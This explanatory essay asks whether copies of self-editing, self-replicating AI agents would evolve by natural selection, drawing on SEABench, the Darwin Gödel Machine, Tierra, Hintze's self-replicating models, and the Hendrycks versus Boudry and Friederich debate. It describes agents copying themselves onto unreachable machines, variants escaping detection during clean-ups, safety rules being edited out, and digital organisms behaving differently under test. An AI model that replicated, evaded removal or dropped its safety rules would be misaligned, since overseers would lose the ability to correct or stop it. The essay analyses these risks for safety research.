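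*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that acted as personal assistants to a fictional user and could edit part of their own harness in response to feedback. None of the tasks asked for anything harmful. With all three models tested, the self-editing agents had safety failures that unchanged agents avoided on the same tasks. For example, an agent that had learned to give complete answers might later tell an outsider more than he needed to know. The self-editing agents also usually completed more tasks. Das and colleagues adjusted the tasks to find cases where only the self-editing agent failed, so the results don't show how often such failures would happen in everyday use.

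### The objection that most changes just break things

A sceptic could reply, with good evidence, that an agent that rewrites itself without supervision will probably break before it becomes dangerous. Only 51.3% of the versions that the Darwin Gödel Machine produced on SWE-bench could still do basic code editing. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) describes an attempt to run the later Hyperagents system on three open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, one of the strongest available. All three produced only empty or broken edits, and the researchers had to use a closed model instead.

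If an agent has no backup and each edit has a 51.3% chance of leaving it able to edit code, it will still be able to edit code after ten edits about once in 800 tries. The Darwin Gödel Machine kept its working versions, so a bad edit wasted only one attempt. An agent on somebody else's server could keep backups too, but it would still need to test each version, and testing was most of the Darwin Gödel Machine's expense. The objection is therefore a good reason to doubt that a stray agent would rapidly make itself much more capable.

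A bad edit can crash an agent and make it harmless, but that is a weak reason to think the agent would be safe, because an edit can also break one part and leave the rest working. Suppose an agent's harness makes it wait a second between requests to a server, and an edit accidentally removes the delay. The agent can still write code, so it passes a test of programming ability, but it now sends requests as fast as the machine allows. Much of the damage from the Morris worm came from a similar fault in the check that was supposed to limit the number of copies on each computer.

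A company's pre-release audit also covers only the version it releases, not the changes the agent later makes to itself. The customer service agent would have passed a safety test at round 50 and failed the same test ten rounds later. If an agent may or may not have saved each of 30 notes, there are over a billion possible combinations, too many to test in advance.

The original tests would still be somewhat useful. An agent that has changed only its notes has the same weights and most of the same knowledge. But notes can add abilities as well as change habits. In Anthropic's experiments on household devices, for example, agents became much better at installing a model when they had notes from earlier generations.

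A developer can deal with much of this by retesting an agent after each change or by preventing it from changing. Neither is possible once the agent runs on machines the developer can't reach. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents*, published in November 2026, calls it an open question whether an agent can stay safe through repeated changes with no human input. Someone who found such an agent could test that copy, but copies on other machines might have changed differently.

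## Whether copies of an AI would evolve

If copies of an agent change in different ways, some may spread better than others. After many generations, most of the surviving copies would descend from the ones that spread best. This is evolution by natural selection, and it can happen without any copy trying to improve itself or anyone choosing the result.

### Three conditions

Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's theory to three conditions:

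- variation: the members of a population differ from one another;
- differences in reproduction: some variants survive and reproduce more than others;
- inheritance: offspring tend to resemble their parents in how well they reproduce.

A population evolves as long as all three of Lewontin's conditions hold. Lewontin did not specify how inheritance has to work, so habits that parents teach their children can evolve, just as genes can. Resources don't have to be scarce either. His example is two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use. If one strain divides every 20 minutes and the other every 30, populations that start equal will differ by 32 to 1 after five hours, without any bacterium intending it.

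Suppose an agent has spread to many machines, and one variant leaves 5% more copies per generation than the rest, perhaps because it happens to use less processor time and fewer owners notice it. If it starts as 1 in 1,000 copies, there are 999 others for each copy of the variant. The ratio improves by a factor of 1.05 each generation, so the variant makes up half the population after n generations, where:

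1.05ⁿ = 999, so n = ln 999 / ln 1.05 ≈ 142

At three days per generation, that takes about 14 months. The worm in the Toronto experiment reached at most seven generations in a week, which would have raised the variant's share only from 1 in 1,000 to about 1.4 in 1,000. A variant that starts as a single copy may also die out by chance. In a population of steady size, its descendants have only about a 9% chance of lasting if the number of offspring varies at random.

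Attempts to remove the agent can make selection much faster, because a partial clean-up favours the variants most likely to survive it. Suppose each clean-up removes 90% of the ordinary copies but only 80% of a variant, and both multiply equally between clean-ups. The ratio of the variant to the other copies doubles each time, so the variant grows from 1 in 1,000 to about half the population in ten rounds. TechRadar's *Experts warn 'evolving AI is like an invasive species'* reports a similar warning from biologists, who compare the process to bacteria becoming resistant to antibiotics. The copies are still worth removing, since a thorough clean-up leaves nothing to evolve.

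If security software misclassifies the variant as harmless and so misses it, the variant is deceptive on the signalling account, as Ofria's digital organisms were, even if nothing in the agent planned the disguise.

### Tierra's parasites

Self-copying programs have evolved in ways that their author did not design. Ray (1991), in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, describes Tierra, a simulated computer whose memory could hold 60,000 instructions. Ray, a biologist, put in one program of 80 instructions that did nothing except copy itself. Tierra divided processor time among the copies, and when the memory was about 80% full, it began to delete programs, starting mainly with the oldest and those that made the most errors. Ray also had Tierra mutate the programs by changing about one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions they copied, so one in every 12 to 31 copies of the original program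 had a mutation of this kind.

Parasites usually appeared within about half an hour on Ray's laptop. The programs used short patterns of instructions as markers, and one mutation turned the marker for the copying routine into the marker for the end of the program. A program with this mutation measured itself as 45 instructions long and left the copying routine out of its offspring. The offspring could not reproduce alone. But programs in Tierra could run one another's code, so the offspring reproduced by running a neighbour's copying routine.

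Some programs with 79 instructions then resisted the parasites, but a new parasite got around their resistance. Later, other programs exploited the parasites. When a parasite ran the copying routine of one of these programs, the program took over the parasite's processor time and used it to copy itself.

Ray helped these programs evolve by designing Tierra's programming language to tolerate mutations. In ordinary machine code, almost any random change breaks the program. He thought that computer viruses and worms could replicate but, fortunately, could not evolve, and that they probably never would. He still kept his programs on a simulated computer, partly because programs that evolved on real ones could be hard to eradicate.

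### Language models that reproduce

Most experiments on AI self-replication have involved copying the model's weights. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, points out that exact copies have no variation, so a model that reproduces this way replicates but cannot evolve. Hintze, who studies artificial life at Dalarna University in Sweden, tested several other ways a language model could reproduce.

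In his main experiments, each model memorises a short text, which he calls its genome, and writes it out when prompted. A surrounding program runs the text as code, which builds a new model and trains it to write out the same text. As with von Neumann's tape, the text serves both as instructions and as something to copy. Models generate each character partly at random, so the text sometimes contains errors, which are the mutations. These models have between about 10,000 and 1.2 million parameters and contain almost no information apart from their own genomes.

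The simplest genome, which Claude Opus 5.5 wrote, was about 1,800 characters long. In each of three generations, 14 or 15 of a model's 20 offspring were exact copies, and the rest were broken. Hintze then added comments, which a computer ignores when it runs a program. A model misspelled "ever" as "evs." in one comment, and all 20 of its offspring inherited the error, as did all 20 offspring of one of those. The misspelling showed variation and inheritance but did not affect reproduction.

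To test selection, Hintze started a population of 100 models with a deliberately poor copier. Only about 5.5% of its offspring were exact copies. Its genome included 48 lines that together determined traits such as the size of its network and how fast it learned, so a mutation could change these slightly without breaking the program. Each model had the same computing budget, which it split between training itself and producing offspring. The next generation was 100 models chosen at random from all the offspring.

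The population nearly died out, with only 7 to 12 working models in each of generations 1 to 3. But after 16 generations there were 88, and on average 92% of their offspring were exact copies. All 88 had inherited the same two mutations. Each mutation had deleted a line break, which disabled two of the 48 lines. One mutation made the network larger and the other made it learn faster. Nobody had selected either change, although Hintze had written the genome so that changes of this kind were possible.

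In an earlier population, Hintze had chosen the parents by how fast they replicated. One mutant was extremely fast because it barely trained its model, and it supplied 99 of the 100 parents in generation 17. Its offspring could not replicate, so the population was extinct by generation 18. Selection depends only on results so far, so it can favour a trait that soon destroys the whole population.

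### What selection leaves alone

In a separate experiment, Hintze followed a single lineage for 300 generations. The first model's genome contained 100 facts, such as the capital of France, and the model could answer a question about each. A model's answers did not affect which offspring continued the lineage. By the end, 26 of the lines of text containing facts had mutated, and the last model answered 84 of the 100 questions correctly. In another lineage, the genome carried a short story that no model used. The story lost its title and shrank from 2,141 characters to 1,282, so each later copy took less computation.

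Selection had the opposite effect on a third lineage, which carried instructions for a simple game of catching falling blocks. Hintze selected offspring for their score, and the instructions were perfect after 107 generations. He had set the model to vary this part of its genome far more than the rest, but a mutation elsewhere still doubled the computing needed for each copy. The mutation persisted because selection did not take computing into account.

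A safety rule in an agent's inherited instructions might decay in a similar way. Suppose the rule is to stay out of hospital computers. If following it doesn't affect how many copies the agent leaves, selection won't remove copies in which an error has corrupted the rule. If following it reduces the number of copies by 5%, a variant without the rule has the same kind of advantage as the variant in the example above. This extrapolates from very small models that have to rewrite their genomes from memory. An agent that copies its instructions as an ordinary file would make far fewer errors, though it might still edit the rule out.

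### Weights as a genome, and a real model

Hintze also tried using the weights as the genome. Each model wrote out a program that copied its weights and made small random changes to them. He ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates, for up to 5,000 generations, and selected for skill at the block-catching game. The average score rose from 50% to between 57% and 60%, then stalled. At the highest mutation rate, most populations died out because harmful mutations accumulated faster than selection removed them.

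Twelve other populations at that rate survived because they stopped mutating. In each, a mutation had turned most of the instruction for changing the weights into a comment, so the models copied their weights exactly. These exact copiers took over because they had no broken offspring. Hintze then ran 80 more populations in which exact copies could not reproduce, and all of them died out.

The last experiment used Qwen3-0.6B, a real language model with 0.6 billion parameters. A model that size contains far too much information to write out as a genome, so Hintze had the parent generate text and trained the offspring on it. The model was also too small to write a working genome itself, so he first trained it to reproduce one from memory. After training on about 2 billion tokens, the offspring copied the genome almost perfectly, but on standard tests it kept only about a third of its parent's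 advantage over random guessing.

Producing this one offspring took about two days on a rented H200 processor and cost $100 to $200, or took three days on a high-end gaming card. A better one, trained on 10 billion tokens, would take 10 to 16 days. A single generation of 100 such offspring would therefore take about four and a half years on one gaming card. Hintze's projections suggest that even with 100 billion tokens, the offspring would fall well short of its parent.

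He concludes that tiny models can already evolve into machines for narrow tasks, but that evolving large, capable ones by teaching is infeasible for now. The tiny ones worry him because they are cheap, and he thinks one selected to exploit a security weakness is "within reach". But they could not start the process themselves, because the smallest model that wrote a working genome had 27 billion parameters, 45 times as many as the model he used for teaching.

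Hintze also argues that evolution of this kind may limit itself. Most mutations are harmful, so selection favours accurate copying, and a language model can reduce its mutation rate to zero, which no living organism can do. He suggests that a model could get around this limit by copying its weights exactly and then fine-tuning the copy on texts it has inherited and altered. He calls this untested idea "Lamarckian self-modification", after the theory that offspring inherit what their parents acquired during life. Hintze ends the paper by asking any AI model reading it not to make itself evolve.

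### Hendrycks's argument

Hintze's experiments leave open what kind of behaviour selection would produce in capable agents. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that it would be selfish. His argument has roughly these steps:

1. Natural selection acts on any population with variation, inheritance and differences in reproduction.
2. AI systems will form such a population, because there will be many different ones, developers will base new ones on old ones, and some will spread more than others.
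3. Competition between companies and between countries will weaken people's control over which systems spread.
4. Natural selection usually favours selfish behaviour, and the conditions under which it favours altruism are unlikely to lead AI systems to treat people well.
5. So the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish.

Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it helps a system or its relatives to spread, often at others' expense. Such behaviour requires no bad intention. For example, the lancet liver fluke, a parasite, makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal is likely to eat the ant and become the fluke's next host.

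Hendrycks is mostly concerned with systems that people choose to use. He imagines one company telling its AI never to break the law, while a competitor tells its AI not to get caught. The competitor's AI has more options, so it tends to do better, and other companies copy it. He also expects millions or billions of AI generations in a human lifetime. The only three-hop chain in the Palisade experiment took about 54 minutes per copy. At that speed, 80 years would allow about 780,000 generations, fewer than Hendrycks expects but far more than the 142 in the example above.

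### The comparison with domestic animals

The first two steps are hard to dispute, but in *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich (2024) deny that these steps support the conclusion. Lewontin's three conditions also describe dog breeding. Dogs vary, puppies resemble their parents, and some dogs have more puppies than others. Yet breeders have made many kinds of dog meek and obedient by killing aggressive dogs or preventing them from breeding. Boudry and Friederich argue that selfishness results from blind selection, in which nobody controls reproduction. Companies decide which AI systems to develop and release, so AI has so far been more like a domestic animal than a wild one.

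They respond to the point about competition with the example of air travel. Airlines compete fiercely, but flying has become much safer because passengers avoid unsafe airlines and governments regulate them. They accept that AI may be harder to regulate, since it has so many uses and even its developers don't fully understand how it works. They also warn that domesticated AI could still be dangerous, since an army could breed AI systems to kill, just as people have bred dogs to fight.

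Domestication is less reassuring if the breeder selects for a trait that makes control harder. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, who warned about escape, think this is likely with AI. HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* summarises their reasoning. Farmers have bred animals for traits such as milk yield, which don't affect people's control over the animals' reproduction, but developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, which may well affect control over the systems' reproduction. Their later *Reply to Boudry* (2026) adds that developers of complex systems can judge them only by their behaviour, so rare but catastrophic failures may go unnoticed.

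Breeding went wrong in Ofria's experiment because the programs he allowed to reproduce came to include fast copiers that stayed still during his test. Boudry and Friederich say they know of no compelling reason to expect AI systems to become gradually more selfish and deceptive over many generations without their developers noticing and selecting against it. Ofria's experiment gives some reason to expect this, although he noticed the problem and eventually solved it.

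### An agent that nobody breeds

Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that the comparison with domestic animals does not cover an agent that copies itself on machines its developers can't reach. They define domestication by who controls reproduction, and describe AI systems that copy themselves without supervision as "going feral", like a farm animal that has escaped and chooses its own mates. They agree with Hendrycks that truly Darwinian competition between such systems could be a grave danger.

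Their disagreement is therefore mostly about how likely AI systems are to reach that state. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry argues that we are further from it than Müller and colleagues suggest. Müller and colleagues reply that AI systems have already copied themselves in experiments. They accept that this ability did not evolve, but say it makes uncontrolled evolution possible, and they want regulation before the danger is obvious.

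People who remove copies of a feral agent influence its evolution, but they don't choose which copies reproduce, as a breeder would. They are more like a gardener who pulls up the weeds he recognises and leaves the ones he mistakes for vegetables. The survivors reproduce, so over time he can end up favouring weeds that look like vegetables. In the same way, removing copies can favour the ones people fail to recognise. A feral agent would start with the tendencies its developers trained into it, and if those were good they might last a long time, but nobody would be maintaining them.

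Boudry and Friederich also doubt that selection among feral AI systems would be blind. They think intelligent systems would plan their own development, as people increasingly plan the development of their crops and technology. This seems plausible for a system that can predict the effects of its changes. Current agents often can't; only about half of the Darwin Gödel Machine's new versions could still edit code. Planning also does not prevent selection between agents with different plans. If some agents plan to spread cautiously and others recklessly, the reckless ones may leave more copies.

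A different reason for reassurance, given in a reply on Boudry's newsletter, is that computer viruses and worms have spread across billions of machines since the 1980s without bringing down civilisation. This is good evidence that people can live with software that copies itself, but weaker evidence about software that evolves, because most computer viruses, according to Boudry and Friederich, have no source of variation. The reply describes viruses as constantly mutating, but much of that change comes from programmers who write new versions or make a virus disguise its code.

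### The objection that digital copies are perfect

The strongest objection to the idea that copies of an AI would evolve is that computers copy files exactly. Living cells can't avoid mutations, but an agent's copies can all be identical, and then none has an advantage for selection to act on. Hintze's results support this objection. Exact copying of weights cannot produce evolution, and in some of his populations selection itself led to exact copying.

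Exact copying satisfies one of Lewontin's conditions for evolution, inheritance, very well, because a file copy preserves any change made to an agent since it was last copied. Exact copying would therefore rule out evolution only if nothing changed an agent during its life. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, list what an agent might change and pass on, including its prompts, memories, tools, code and the small sets of added weights that some kinds of fine-tuning produce. They suggest that regulators ask whether a system can "become a lineage", as well as how capable it is.

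There is fairly good evidence that AI agents can evolve through edits to their instructions. The Darwin Gödel Machine met all three of Lewontin's conditions, but people wrote the program that chose the parents, so this was selective breeding rather than natural selection. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, makes the same point about current methods that improve prompts and models through repeated variation and selection. In the Palisade experiment, agents did spread from machine to machine, but they passed on their prompt unchanged. Nobody has shown a spreading agent editing its instructions in ways that affect how many copies it leaves.

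Accumulated memory has come closer to evolving. In Anthropic's experiments on household devices, the notes that improved installation varied between agents, passed to later generations, and affected a step that an agent needs to reproduce. But the improvement came from learning within a line, rather than from one line outcompeting another. If two groups of agents had different notes, and one group installed itself successfully 84% of the time (the best rate in those experiments) and the other 45% (the starting rate), selection would follow automatically. If each copy made one attempt per round, the ratio between the groups would change by a factor of 1.84/1.45, or about 1.27, per round. The better group would then grow from 1 in 1,000 to half the population in about 29 rounds.

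For copies of an AI to evolve, they must record what they did differently and pass it on. Copies of the Toronto worm tried different ways of breaking into the same machine, partly because language models choose their words with some randomness. If a copy succeeds by luck and saves nothing about how it did so, its offspring will be no better at breaking in than any others.

Shao and colleagues showed that fine-tuning can change how an agent behaves, and anyone who copies the new weights copies the change too. But Hintze knows of no experiment in which models inherit and alter the texts they learn from and selection acts on those texts. Because fine-tuning needs so much memory, evolution by this route also seems likely to come later than evolution through changes to notes and instructions.

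Different hardware is the most speculative source of variation. Boudry and Friederich mention that copying errors depend on equipment quality, electrical noise and cosmic rays, and they criticise Hendrycks for not saying where mutations in AI systems would come from. At one error per 10 billion bits, roughly the upper limit they quote for copying DNA in complex cells, a copy of a 119-gigabyte model would have about 95 wrong bits. Software that transfers large files normally detects such errors and resends the damaged part, so the real number should be far lower. The few remaining errors would probably be harmful or have no noticeable effect. A larger change could occur if an agent had to compress its weights to fit a smaller machine. Copies made from that machine would inherit the compressed version, which might be less capable but able to run in more places. This is conjecture, because none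 of the self-replication experiments followed such a change across generations.

Hintze's finding that selection favours exact copying also depends on his setting, where nothing was trying to remove the models. If every copy of an agent is identical, defenders who can detect one can detect them all. A varied population might include some copies that the defenders' method misses. But biologists have found that selection tends to lower mutation rates even when a higher rate would help in the long run, so the variation might be gone by the time it was needed.

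A capable agent might be able to read about a new defence and rewrite its instructions the same day, instead of waiting for a useful mutation. By comparison, a variant with a 5% advantage needs 142 generations to become common. Most new variation in such agents would probably come from deliberate changes, and natural selection would affect which of those changes lasted.
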